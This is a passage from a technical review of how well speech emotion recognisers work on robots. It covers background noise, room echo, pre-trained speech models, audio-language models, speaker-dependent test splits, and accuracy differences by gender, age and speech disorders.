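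Background voices are a special case because they contain the pitch, resonances, pauses and emotion that the recogniser is trained to detect. A network with one microphone and no information about who is speaking to the robot can't distinguish an angry user from an angry voice on television. The radio shows in Leem and colleagues' recordings contained voices as well as music and sound effects. The voices may be one reason performance fell so far at 10 dB, but Leem and colleagues did not test them separately. Lakomkin and colleagues kept human voices out of their training noise, so their score of 0.411 on the iCub is not evidence that the same augmentation would work in a room with a television on.

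Echo differs from all of these because it is made of the speech itself. Engineers describe it by the reverberation time, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. For the office in the Aachen database, this is 0.48 seconds, so sound fades by 125 dB per second. If a vowel is at −20 dB and its echo starts at about the same level, the echo is still at −32.5 dB a tenth of a second later, in a pause that should be at −60 dB. The echo fills the pause much as the fan noise did, but speaking louder doesn't help, because the echo gets louder too. Each syllable's pitch also lingers under the next, which blurs the rise and fall of the voice.

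Eyben and colleagues measured the effects of echo and noise separately. They combined real room responses with recorded noise, pairing restaurant-style chatter with a lecture room and a stairway, street noise with a meeting room, and music with a large chapel. On a task with three levels of interest, echo alone lowered UAR by about 10 points, and noise at 0 dB lowered it by another 8. The chapel with music gave the worst results, but because noise and room were always paired, we can't tell which of the two caused this.

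One feature, which measures how strongly loudness changes from moment to moment, had a correlation of 0.651 with arousal on clean speech but −0.052 in the echoing, noisy recordings. The second figure pools all four acoustic conditions, so it includes the differences between rooms. The feature may still work within a single room, but a robot that moves between rooms can't rely on it.

Training on other disturbances does little to help a model handle echo. Jaiswal and Mower Provost found it hard to improve performance on echoing speech this way, possibly because none of their other noises contained speech. *Speaker Retrieval in the Wild* (2025), a study of speaker recognition, also found echo harder to handle than other kinds of noise, and attributes this to its resemblance to speech. One of the study's two systems coped with reverberation times under a second, but the other failed above a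 quarter of a second, even though its training data included room impulse responses.

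## Are large pre-trained speech models less sensitive to noise?

The iCub networks were trained on less than twelve hours of acted dialogue. Most recent recognisers start from a self-supervised speech model, a large network already trained on thousands of hours of unlabelled speech. These models score higher than older networks both on clean speech and in noise. That doesn't show whether they are less sensitive to noise, because a model that scores higher on clean speech can lose just as much in noise and still score higher than the older network.

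### Learning from masked speech

Emotion labels are expensive, so self-supervised pre-training uses unlabelled speech, which is plentiful. The network learns to predict short hidden stretches of a recording from the surrounding speech.

*Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2022) compared several versions of two pre-trained speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. In both, seven convolutional layers turn the raw waveform into one vector of 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. The vectors then pass through 12 transformer layers in the base size (95 million parameters) or 24 in the large size (317 million). During pre-training, a fixed placeholder replaces the vectors at some time steps.

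For wav2vec 2.0, the target at a hidden step is an entry $q_t$ from a learned codebook of sound patterns. The network has to pick it out of a set $Q_t$ that also contains the entries from other hidden steps in the same recording. If $c_t$ is the network's output, $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between two vectors and $\kappa$ is a constant, the training loss is

$$L_t = -\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(c_t,q_t)/\kappa}}{\sum_{q\in Q_t} e^{\text{sim}(c_t,q)/\kappa}}$$

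The loss is small when the output resembles the true entry much more than the wrong ones. Since the wrong entries come from the same recording, the changing speech sounds help to tell them apart, while a steady hum doesn't. This is a reason to expect some insensitivity to background noise, though the argument is based on the design rather than on measurements.

HuBERT learns to predict which group each masked audio frame belongs to. A clustering algorithm forms these groups, first from the frames' mel-frequency cepstral coefficients and later from the network's own internal vectors.

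If the pre-training recordings are clean, as audiobooks mostly are, neither method trains the network to handle noise. According to Li, Microsoft's WavLM keeps HuBERT's task but mixes background noise or a second voice into the input, while the correct answers stay the same. The network therefore has to give the same answer for a frame with and without the noise. Another approach is to vary the recordings. One version of wav2vec 2.0, called "robust", adds about 3,000 hours, mostly telephone calls, to 60,000 hours of audiobooks.

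To turn such a model into an emotion recogniser, Wagner and colleagues averaged the vectors from the last transformer layer over the utterance and added two small layers that output arousal, dominance and valence. They trained the model on 62 hours of MSP-Podcast to maximise CCC. Training updated the transformer layers (fine-tuning) but left the convolutional layers fixed. Five passes through the data were enough, compared with 60 for CNN14, a 14-layer convolutional network that they trained from scratch for comparison.

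### Wagner and colleagues' noise tests

Wagner and colleagues tested CNN14 and seven pre-trained models on eleven altered versions of each test set. In nine versions, they added natural sounds, human sounds other than speech, or household sounds, each at 20, 10 and 0 dB. In the other two, they sped up a short segment by 25% or slowly changed the loudness. They took these alterations from Jaiswal and Mower Provost's study and kept only those that leave the perceived emotion unchanged.

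The robust version of wav2vec 2.0 did best overall. On clean MSP-Podcast clips its CCC was 0.745 for arousal, 0.634 for dominance and 0.635 for valence. The added sounds changed these scores as follows:

| Added sound | SNR | Arousal | Dominance | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 20 dB | −0.019 | +0.012 | −0.003 |
| Natural | 10 dB | −0.038 | +0.001 | −0.051 |
| Natural | 0 dB | −0.145 | −0.081 | −0.221 |
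| Human | 20 dB | −0.011 | +0.005 | −0.007 |
| Human | 10 dB | −0.053 | −0.036 | −0.080 |
| Human | 0 dB | −0.254 | −0.195 | −0.278 |
| Household | 20 dB | −0.011 | +0.007 | −0.005 |
| Household | 10 dB | −0.026 | −0.003 | −0.031 |
| Household | 0 dB | −0.124 | −0.081 | −0.170 |

The pre-trained model's score declined in a very different pattern from those of the older networks. Jaiswal and Mower Provost's network had already lost about a third of its score at 20 dB and lost little more as the noise increased. The pre-trained model lost almost nothing at 20 dB, and most of its loss came between 10 and 0 dB. The two studies used different measures (UAR and CCC), so only the shape of the decline is comparable.

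A robot may well operate at noise levels where performance drops steeply. The PR2's average SNR of 5 dB lies between two of the levels that Wagner and colleagues tested, and they did not test echo. Grágeda and colleagues later tested wav2vec 2.0 on the PR2 itself, with both noise and echo present.

At 0 dB, human sounds harmed performance the most, reducing the valence score from 0.635 to 0.357. The human sounds in the ESC-50 collection include laughter and crying, so some of the added sounds probably conveyed emotion themselves.

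### Smaller losses or a higher start?

Averaged over all eleven alterations, the scores for CNN14 and the robust wav2vec 2.0 were:

| Score | CNN14 clean | CNN14 altered | wav2vec 2.0 clean | wav2vec 2.0 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, MSP-Podcast | 0.658 | 0.505 | 0.745 | 0.677 |
| Dominance, MSP-Podcast | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.634 | 0.591 |
| Valence, MSP-Podcast | 0.248 | 0.171 | 0.635 | 0.552 |
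| Arousal, IEMOCAP | 0.431 | 0.442 | 0.663 | 0.616 |

For valence on MSP-Podcast, whether CNN14 or wav2vec 2.0 is more robust depends on whether the drop in score is measured in absolute terms or relative to the clean score. CNN14 had a slightly smaller absolute drop (0.077, against 0.083 for wav2vec 2.0), but this was 31% of its clean score, compared with 13% for wav2vec 2.0.

Absolute loss makes weak models look more robust than they are, because a model with a CCC of 0.248 can lose only that much before it reaches zero. In Wagner and colleagues' overall averages, CNN14 had the smallest change of all eight models, −0.047, against −0.068 for the robust wav2vec 2.0. They attribute this mostly to IEMOCAP, where CNN14 scored low with or without noise. Relative loss makes more sense for CCC, since zero means no agreement. The score in noise matters most when choosing a model for a robot, and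 0.552 is clearly better than 0.171.

The advantage in noise can also be split into two parts. Write $C$ for a model's clean score, $N$ for its score in noise and $L = C - N$ for its loss. Then for models A and B

$$N_A - N_B = (C_A - C_B) + (L_B - L_A)$$

For arousal on MSP-Podcast, wav2vec 2.0 led CNN14 by 0.087 on clean clips and 0.172 on altered ones, so about half of its advantage on altered clips came from a higher score on clean clips and half from a smaller loss. For valence, it led by 0.387 on clean clips and 0.381 on altered ones, so the whole advantage was already present without noise. On IEMOCAP, a corpus neither model had trained on, the arousal lead shrank from 0.232 on clean clips to 0.174 on altered ones.

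Comparing two models with nearly the same clean score avoids the problem. The large HuBERT and the robust wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.636 and 0.635 for valence on clean clips, and 0.535 and 0.552 on the altered clips. The robust wav2vec 2.0, which was pre-trained on more varied audio, did better on the altered clips, but the gap is small, each result comes from a single training run, and the two models also differ in their pre-training task.

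Pre-training alone doesn't guarantee robustness either. The base-size HuBERT lost 29% of its valence score, nearly as much as CNN14. Wagner and colleagues suggest that robustness comes mainly from the transformer architecture, because the internal vectors of a wav2vec 2.0 network trained from scratch also didn't cluster by speaker or corpus. However, their noise results don't include that network, so this explanation is still a guess for noise robustness.

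### Valence from the words

Tone of voice carries little information about valence, so it doesn't easily explain the rise in clean CCC from 0.248 to 0.635. Wagner and colleagues suspected that the models were picking up words. To test this, they had a speech synthesiser read transcripts of about half of the MSP-Podcast test clips in a neutral voice, which kept the words but removed the speaker's emotional tone. CNN14's valence score on these clips was zero, while the robust wav2vec 2.0 still scored 0.426 and the large HuBERT 0.465.

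*Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with a different synthesiser and automatic transcripts. Valence reached 0.386 even though about a third of the transcribed words were wrong. Arousal and dominance scored 0.041 and 0.048, so the words helped only with valence.

The model comes to rely on words during fine-tuning. When Wagner and colleagues froze the transformer layers and trained only the output layers, valence performance fell to 0.021 on the neutral synthetic speech and to 0.40 on real speech, the latter still well above CNN14. So the pre-trained model seems to predict valence from tone better than CNN14 does, and using words improves its predictions considerably further.

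Two further results fit this. With only 6 of its 24 transformer layers, the model kept almost all of its arousal score (0.730), but its valence score fell to 0.416. A 12-layer version trained on 5% of the data scored 0.586 for arousal and only 0.240 for valence. Wagner and colleagues point out that more varied training text gives a model more chances to connect particular words with emotions.

The model's use of words is fairly crude. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues synthesised sentences such as "That was an excellent flight" and measured the model's predicted valence on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentences with negative, neutral and positive words averaged 0.395, 0.565 and 0.692. Adding a negation lowered the prediction in every group, including the negative one, where it should have gone up. Only the drop for neutral words was statistically significant. The likely cause is that training clips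 with more negations were labelled with slightly lower valence. Words like "really" or "somewhat" made almost no difference.

A model that gets valence partly from words should lose that information when noise hides them. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) tested how well Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognition models, recognizes Javanese and Sundanese in noise. The smallest version, trained on clean Javanese, had a word error rate of 60% in quiet, 72% at 10 dB, 84% at 5 dB and 101% at 0 dB. (The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words also count as errors.) This is an extreme case, since larger versions degraded less and this one already performed poorly in quiet.

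Wagner and colleagues' results are consistent with noise hiding the words. At 0 dB, the robust wav2vec 2.0 lost a larger share of its valence score than of its arousal score for every type of sound: 35% against 19% for natural sounds, 44% against 34% for human sounds and 27% against 17% for household sounds. But CNN14, which didn't use words, also lost a larger share of valence than of arousal. Adding noise to the neutral synthetic clips would measure the effect on the words directly, but Wagner and colleagues tested noise only on real recordings.

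### WavLM in babble

The best direct comparison of WavLM with older models on emotion comes from Tzeng, Busso and Lee (2025), in *Joint Learning using Mixture-of-Expert-Based Representation for Speech Enhancement and Robust Emotion Recognition*. They trained the same classifier on top of HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, using clean MSP-Podcast clips labelled as anger, sadness, happiness or neutral. They then tested it on clips with babble, the sound of other people's overlapping speech. The macro F-scores were:

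| SNR | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 0.422 | 0.502 | 0.555 |
| 5 dB | 0.303 | 0.406 | 0.506 |
| 0 dB | 0.191 | 0.311 | 0.410 |
| −5 dB | 0.136 | 0.233 | 0.287 |

WavLM performed best at every babble level. Tzeng and colleagues conclude that it is inherently more robust and suggest that this is because its pre-training included noise and overlapping speech. The comparison has no scores for clean speech, though, so WavLM might have had some of its lead even without babble.

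The declines below 10 dB give some indication of how sensitive each model is to noise. Between 10 and 0 dB, HuBERT's score fell by 55%, wav2vec 2.0's by 38% and WavLM's by 26%. WavLM's lead over wav2vec 2.0 grew from 0.053 to 0.099, which its higher starting score alone would not explain. The lead shrank again at −5 dB, but by then the scores had little room left to fall. If the test set has the same mix of emotions as the corpus, guessing uniformly would score about 0.22 and always answering "neutral" about 0.17. HuBERT scored below both at −5 dB.

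WavLM also differs from HuBERT in the amount of pre-training audio and in a detail of its transformer layers, so its advantage can't be attributed to noisy pre-training alone. *SpeechLLM Meets Federated Learning for End-to-End ASR* (2026) lists three pre-training collections for the large WavLM (LibriLight, GigaSpeech and VoxPopuli), whereas the large HuBERT used only LibriLight.

A study of a different task separates robustness to noise from better accuracy in quiet more clearly. *Self-Supervised Models for Phoneme Recognition* (2025) compared how well a smaller WavLM and another transformer system recognised speech sounds in children's reading, in real classroom noise. On one part of the test set, WavLM had a higher error rate than the other system in quiet recordings (12.5% against 10.6%), the same rate in moderate noise (17.1%) and a lower rate in loud noise (26.8% against 30.0%). Better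 accuracy in quiet therefore can't explain WavLM's advantage in loud noise. Finding out whether the same holds for emotion recognition would require comparing noisy scores with clean ones.

Background voices remain harder to handle than ambient noise. In a separate set of runs, Tzeng and colleagues' WavLM classifier scored 0.299 in babble at −5 dB and 0.426 in ambient noise from the Freesound collection at the same level. The gap was smaller at 5 dB, with scores of 0.508 in babble and 0.554 in ambient noise. These results fit the suspicion that voices may have contributed to the large losses on Leem and colleagues' smartphone recordings.

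Training on noisy speech still helps, even with WavLM. When Tzeng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on clips with babble at 5 dB, its score in babble at 0 dB rose from 0.416 to 0.520. In ambient noise, which was not in the fine-tuning data, it rose from 0.508 to 0.543. At 10 dB there was hardly any difference. They left out room echo to isolate the effect of noise, so the results don't cover reverberant rooms.

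Good transcription in noise does not show that Whisper can recognise emotion on a noisy robot. *SpeechLLM Meets Federated Learning for End-to-End ASR* describes Whisper as robust to background noise and credits its medium version with 680,000 hours of training audio. But Whisper was trained to transcribe, and a transcript is the same whether the speaker sounds pleased or furious. In *Prompt Amplification and Zero-Shot Late Fusion in Audio-Language Models* (2026), Whisper models gave worse results on emotion than WavLM and HuBERT models of similar size. Published noise tests of Whisper as an emotion recogniser are hard to find, if they exist.

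### The Interspeech 2025 challenge

The largest recent comparison of emotion recognisers is the challenge on emotion in naturalistic conditions at Interspeech, the annual speech technology conference. Reddy Naini and colleagues report that 93 teams took part. The teams used Interspeech's release of more than 324 hours of MSP-Podcast speech to predict either emotion classes or arousal, valence and dominance.

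Text contributed substantially to the results. Reddy Naini and colleagues identify the combination of pre-trained audio and text models as particularly effective. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the winner for arousal, valence and dominance. Their best system added text embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of the words), predicted the speaker's gender as a side task, and trained on clips whose raters did not agree. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that models using only the words could match acoustic models and sometimes outperform them.

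In Wagner and colleagues' study, adding text slightly lowered the valence scores of the two best models. Poor transcripts may explain part of the difference, since the study used the same speech recogniser that got about a third of the words wrong in the study by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues. If so, a robot in noise would have the same problem, because its text model would also be working from bad transcripts.

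Despite its name, the challenge used fairly clean recordings, because MSP-Podcast's creators had filtered out noisy clips and overlapping voices before labelling. It therefore did not test robustness to noise, although *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), a thesis, names environmental noise among the difficulties of natural speech and adopts the challenge as a rigorous testbed for such conditions. The challenge results, including those of the system that Feng and colleagues entered for emotion classification, describe performance on spontaneous speech with little noise, and there is no reason to expect the same performance on a robot.

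### Audio-language models

An audio-language model is a large language model that also takes sound as input. A robot that already uses one for conversation could ask it how the user sounds, without a separate emotion recogniser. But the model can answer from the words alone, so a good score on an ordinary corpus doesn't show that it uses the voice.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built a test to separate the two. Their benchmark, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions and four kinds of material:

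- neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken with different emotions
- speech in which words and tone express the same emotion
- sarcastic speech, in which they conflict
- sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs

The models received no training on the task. With only the audio as input, they answered the following percentages correctly:

| Model | Neutral words | Words match tone | Sarcasm | No words |
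|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.6 | 36.9 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 30.7 | 35.8 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 | 42.4 | 37.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 22.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 22.7 |
| Uniform guessing | 12.5 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Always the most common label | 16.9 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

On sarcasm and on sounds without words, every model did worse than a program that always gives the most common label. When words and tone agreed, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 38.8% right from the transcript alone and 40.2% from the transcript and audio together, so the audio added very little. On neutral sentences, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8% when Chen and colleagues added the transcript to the audio, even though the audio already contained the same words.

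Chen and colleagues conclude that these models largely transcribe instead of listening. That fairly describes their main behavior, but it is a little too strong for the best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni did more than twice as well as guessing on neutral sentences, where the words give no help, so they evidently use some of the tone. All five models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use tone better.

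LISTEN has no noise condition, and published tests of audio-language models on emotion in noise are hard to find, as they are for Whisper. These models depend on words, and Chen and colleagues found that they tend to answer "neutral" when the words are neutral or absent. If a fan or a television hid the words, such a model might call everyone neutral, including a user who is shouting at the robot. Because most speech in a home is neutral, that failure could go unnoticed for a long time.

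## How much does accuracy depend on who is speaking, and how?

The iCub and PR2 tests changed the sound but used the same speakers. A robot in a home will also hear people whose voices are in no corpus, and voices differ between people in many of the same ways that one person's voice changes with mood. Excitement raises pitch, loudness and tempo, but some people always speak in a high, loud and fast voice. Voices also change with age, accents differ in melody and rhythm, and some illnesses make speech so flat and weak that a contented person sounds sad.

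A small calculation shows how much this can cost. Write the pitch $x$ of an utterance as

$$x = b_s + e + \varepsilon$$

where $b_s$ is the habitual pitch of speaker $s$, $e$ is the shift that emotion causes and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. Suppose excitement adds 30 hertz, the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 15 hertz, and habitual pitch varies between people with a standard deviation of 40 hertz. If half the utterances are calm, half are excited and the variation follows normal distributions, a recogniser that knows the speaker's habitual pitch can get 84% of utterances right. A recogniser that doesn't know it has to use one threshold for everyone and gets 64%, where guessing gives 50%. These numbers are invented, and real recognisers use many features at once, but loudness and tempo have personal baselines too.

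### Testing on speakers the model already knows

Researchers can unintentionally hide this problem by splitting a corpus at random. Clips of the same person then end up in both the training and the test data, so the model has already learned how the test speakers sound. According to *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), half of earlier IEMOCAP studies split the ten speakers this way. Acting partners also have to be on the same side of the split, because a clip of one actor often contains some of the other's speech. The iCub study met this condition.

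Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how much the random split inflates scores. They took seven recognisers from five published papers and trained each twice with the same settings, first with a random split and then with the test speakers held out. Their three main corpora, RAVDESS (24 speakers), EMO-DB (10) and SAVEE (4), contain acted speech. The table gives UAR in per cent, first with shared speakers and then with new ones. It omits two variants of the convolutional network that gave nearly the same results.

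| Recogniser | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 with a small classifier | 85.5 → 69.8 | 96.7 → 86.2 | 82.4 → 56.1 |
| EmoFormer (convolutional layers and a transformer) | 91.2 → 54.7 | 93.0 → 60.9 | 88.0 → 26.7 |
| Convolutional network | 83.5 → 35.6 | 92.2 → 53.2 | 87.4 → 21.1 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 74.5 → 50.9 | 77.5 → 57.2 | 61.0 → 31.4 |
| Transformer on spectrogram images | 50.7 → 37.2 | 60.6 → 49.5 | 52.0 → 27.6 |
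| Chance | 12.5 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

Every score fell when the models were tested on speakers who weren't in the training data, and the ranking changed. EmoFormer beats wav2vec 2.0 on RAVDESS by 6 points when the training and test data share speakers, but trails it by 15 when the speakers are new. Anyone who used the shared-speaker scores to choose a model for a robot that will meet new people would have picked the wrong one.

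Each actor in the acted corpora performs every emotion, so knowing only who is speaking barely helps a model identify the emotion in a clip. A random split helps because it puts clips from the same actor in both the training and test sets, which lets the model learn how that person sounds when angry or sad. Baah-Mensah and Owusu therefore go too far in concluding that most of the published performance on these corpora comes from recognising speakers, not emotions.

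Depression detection differs from emotion recognition because a speaker normally has the same diagnosis in every clip, so a model can get the diagnosis right by recognising the voice. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) reports accuracy of only 62% to 67% when a model's features hardly identified the speaker, and much higher accuracy only when they did.

The gap in the table is also wider because some of the original papers altered the clips before splitting them, which put altered copies of test clips into the training data. This may explain why EmoFormer fell from 80.4% to 49.6% on a fourth corpus, EARS, even though it has 107 speakers. EARS has 749 clips in this test, or seven per speaker, and covers seven emotions. If each speaker has one clip per emotion, the model could hardly have learned how a test speaker sounds when angry except from an altered copy of the test clip.

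Holding out speakers also leaves fewer voices to learn from. SAVEE has only two speakers left for training after one is set aside for testing and another for tuning. The wav2vec 2.0 and recurrent recognisers used no altered copies of recordings, so their losses of 10 to 30 points are the better guide to how much accuracy is inflated when the same speakers appear in training and testing.

Wav2vec 2.0 scored highest for new speakers on all three corpora. Only the transformer on spectrogram images had a similarly small drop in accuracy, and it did poorly even on speakers in its training data. Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest that pre-training on 960 hours of speech made wav2vec 2.0's features largely independent of the speaker. They tested only one pre-trained model, but the result agrees with Wagner and colleagues' observation that the internal vectors of such models don't cluster by speaker.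 This smaller dependence on the speaker is a reason to prefer a pre-trained model on a robot even in a quiet room.

Scores for new speakers may still be optimistic, because actors in such corpora usually read the same few sentences, and people talking to a robot will say different ones from those in a corpus like RAVDESS. Atmaja and Sasou (2022), in *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, found that new sentences lowered scores more than new speakers did.

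### Individuals, gender and accent

Accuracy also varies from one new speaker to another, which an average doesn't show. In *Speech Emotion Recognition from Glottal Flow Signals Using 1D Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben-Dom, Watson and McCann used the JL corpus, which was recorded for human-robot interaction. In it, four professional voice actors from New Zealand speak 15 neutral sentences with five emotions. Holding out each actor in turn, they got between 35% and 46% of clips right, where chance is 20%. Accuracy was consistently lower for one of the two men than for the other three speakers. These figures are slightly too high, because they tuned each network on other clips of the person they tested it on.

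In Baah-Mensah and Owusu's EMO-DB tests, the recurrent network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 13 points across the ten held-out speakers. With about 54 clips per speaker, chance alone would produce about 7. The accuracy of wav2vec 2.0, a pre-trained model, had a standard deviation of 4 points, no more than chance would produce. But on SAVEE its standard deviation was 11 points, well above the 4 or 5 expected there from chance, so its accuracy also depends on the speaker.

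Average differences between men and women are smaller. In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained 96 recognisers on six corpora, using 15 self-supervised models and one conventional feature set. Recognition was slightly better for women overall. On MSP-Podcast, the macro F-scores for women and men differed by only about one point in the better models.

The gaps for single emotions were much larger. On MSP-Podcast, the F-score for anger was about 8 to 10 points higher for women. On BIIC-Podcast, a corpus of Mandarin podcasts, the F-score for happiness was about 29 points higher for women, while the F-score for neutral speech was about 25 points higher for men. The pattern hardly changed when Lin and colleagues swapped one pre-trained model for another, so they looked for the cause in the training data. They found that each gender tended to score higher on the emotions that were more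 common in its clips. The correlation ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 on the acted corpora and from 0.22 to 0.62 on the podcasts. The highest correlations came from MSP-IMPROV, which has only four emotions, so they rest on very few data points.

Part of this link is arithmetic, because the F-score for an emotion rises when that emotion is more common, even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model correctly labels 60% of happy clips and wrongly labels 10% of all other clips as happy, for women and men alike. If 40% of the women's clips are happy, 80% of the model's "happy" labels for women are correct and the F-score is 0.69. If only 20% of the men's clips are happy, 60% of its "happy" labels for men are correct and the F-score is 0.60, about 9 points lower.

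A model can also learn a bias from the same imbalance, such as predicting "happy" more readily when the voice is female. Comparing recall and false alarms separately for each gender would distinguish the two. Only the learned bias is a fault in the model, and in a robot the resulting errors affect every woman who speaks to it.

There is less evidence about accent. Of the 98 actors in the BERSt dataset, described below, 26 have a first language other than English, but *BERSting at the Screams* (Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the emotion results only by distance and shouting. The test set contains a tenth of the actors, so it probably includes about three non-native speakers, too few for a comparison anyway.

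### Children and older adults

Social robots often work with children and older people, the speakers that emotion corpora cover worst. Children's voices are higher than adults', and their pitch and articulation change quickly as they grow. Models trained on adults also have trouble recognising children's words. *Automatic Screening for Children with Speech Disorder using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) reports that wav2vec 2.0 had a word error rate of 2.6% on adults reading audiobooks, and 25.7% and 43.9% on two collections of children's speech. The best emotion recognisers infer valence partly from words, so they probably predict it less accurately for children, even in a quiet room.

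A recogniser can do well on children if it trains on them. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ChildVox*, adapted six pre-trained models to C-BESD, a corpus of children's speech with the labels anger, happiness, neutral and sadness. The macro F-scores were:

| Pre-trained model | Pre-training | Macro F-score |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM Large | Mostly adult speech | 0.892 |
| SSAST | General audio | 0.753 |
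| BabyHuBERT | Mostly child-centred audio | 0.665 |
| wav2vec-LB | Mostly child-centred audio | 0.658 |
| voc2vec-HuBERT | Non-verbal voice sounds | 0.566 |
| Whisper Large | Transcription | 0.532 |

WavLM learned to recognise children's emotions despite being pre-trained on adults. The two models with child-centred pre-training scored lower, but Feng and colleagues kept those models' weights frozen while adapting WavLM, so the comparison was uneven. They adapted Whisper in the same way as WavLM and it still scored lowest, which fits the suspicion that training for transcription makes a network discard tone.

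These scores show that labelled recordings of children, where they exist, can solve much of the problem. None of them measures how well a recogniser trained on adults would work with a child, which is the situation of a robot with an off-the-shelf model.

For older adults the recordings are scarce. Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, cite a count of 92 emotion datasets, of which five included people aged 65 or over. They tested Wagner and colleagues' published recogniser on 12 teenagers aged 15 to 19 and 12 adults aged 55 to 82, all native speakers of Danish. Each person said "It is time to get ready" in English and in Danish, trying to sound angry, calm, happy and sad. Borre and colleagues then measured the distance between the predicted and the intended point on a map of valence and arousal. Smaller is better:

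| Emotion | English, teenagers | English, 55+ | Danish, teenagers | Danish, 55+ | Always the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.504 | 0.590 | 0.472 | 0.435 | 0.50 |
| Calm | 0.409 | 0.465 | 0.492 | 0.470 | 0.63 |
| Happiness | 0.472 | 0.527 | 0.568 | 0.590 | 0.50 |
| Sadness | 0.396 | 0.372 | 0.285 | 0.372 | 0.50 |

They found no statistically significant difference between the age groups and see this as a sign of some robustness to age. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. With 12 people per group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. Here that would be roughly 0.2, or nearly half of the typical distance.

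The last column gives the distance for a program that ignores the voice and always answers with the centre of the map, calculated from the target points of the pilot study. For anger and happiness, the recogniser was about as far off as this program, and for Danish happiness it was further off. The speaker's age can hardly affect predictions that carry so little information.

The speakers may explain part of the failure. They were not actors, and the one participant with acting experience did better than the rest on all four emotions. Also, no listener checked whether the speakers sounded happy.

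### People with speech disorders

Dysarthria is a speech disorder in which a neurological condition, such as Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy, weakens or disrupts the muscles used for speaking. It often makes pitch and loudness monotonous and can change tempo, and these are the main cues to arousal. Transcripts are also less reliable. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that speech recognisers' word error rates often exceed 30% for moderate dysarthria and 60% for severe cases.

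Alhinti, Cunningham and Christensen (2023), in *The Dysarthric Expressed Emotional Database (DEED)*, recorded four speakers with dysarthria and 21 without, each expressing six emotions and speaking neutrally. Listeners tried to name the intended emotion from the audio alone. Averaged across emotions, they correctly identified 53% of the recordings from eight of the typical speakers. For the four speakers with dysarthria, the figures were 54%, 41%, 36% and 21%, where chance is 14%.

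Of the four speakers, the one whose emotions were recognised best has mild dysarthria, and listeners understood her emotions as well as those of typical speakers. The one recognised worst has severe dysarthria, and listeners heard most of her emotions as sad or neutral. Her overall accuracy was 22.8%, which Alhinti and colleagues count as above chance. However, always answering "neutral" would score 25%, because a quarter of the clips are neutral. Her 21% average across the emotions shows that her speech conveys some information about emotion, though very little.

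Better training on ordinary labels can't solve this problem. Corpora such as MSP-Podcast record what listeners perceive, so a model trained on their judgments would call this woman sad when she is happy, and that answer would match its labels.

Alhinti and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each speaker's own recordings, using 64 clips for training and 16 for testing in each round. It correctly identified 27% of the emotions of the speaker with severe dysarthria and 64% for the one with mild dysarthria. Both figures were higher than the listeners', so these voices contain emotional cues that strangers miss. The classifier did slightly better than the listeners for one of the other two speakers and slightly worse for the other. Four people are too few for a general figure, and the study didn't test a recogniser trained on other speakers, so it doesn't show how much personal training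 improved accuracy.

### Raised voices and the Lombard effect

The same person also sounds different in different rooms. In noise, people unintentionally speak louder and at a higher pitch, and more of the voice's energy moves to higher frequencies. This is the Lombard effect, which Étienne Lombard described in 1911. Adding noise to a clean recording afterwards can't reproduce these changes, because the speaker never heard the noise. In the microphone equation, such a test changes the noise $n$ but not the speech $s$, even though $s$ depends on $n$ in a real room.

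This makes simulated tests wrong in two opposite ways. Suppose a television would bring the SNR at the robot down to 5 dB for someone speaking at their usual level. If they speak 6 dB louder in response, the real SNR is 11 dB, and a simulation at 5 dB exaggerates how much speech the noise covers. But the louder, higher voice also resembles excitement or anger, so the robot may overestimate arousal, and a simulation with calm recordings wouldn't reveal this error. Turning up the volume of the training clips doesn't help much, since it leaves pitch and the balance of frequencies unchanged.

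People raise their voices in response to the noise at their own ears. The robot's fans are much fainter to a person two metres away than at the robot's own microphones, so this ego noise can mask speech without making the person speak louder. A television next to the sofa masks speech and also makes the person speak louder. Loudspeaker tests with recorded clips, such as those on the iCub and PR2, may therefore be fairly realistic for fan noise but less so for noise in the room.

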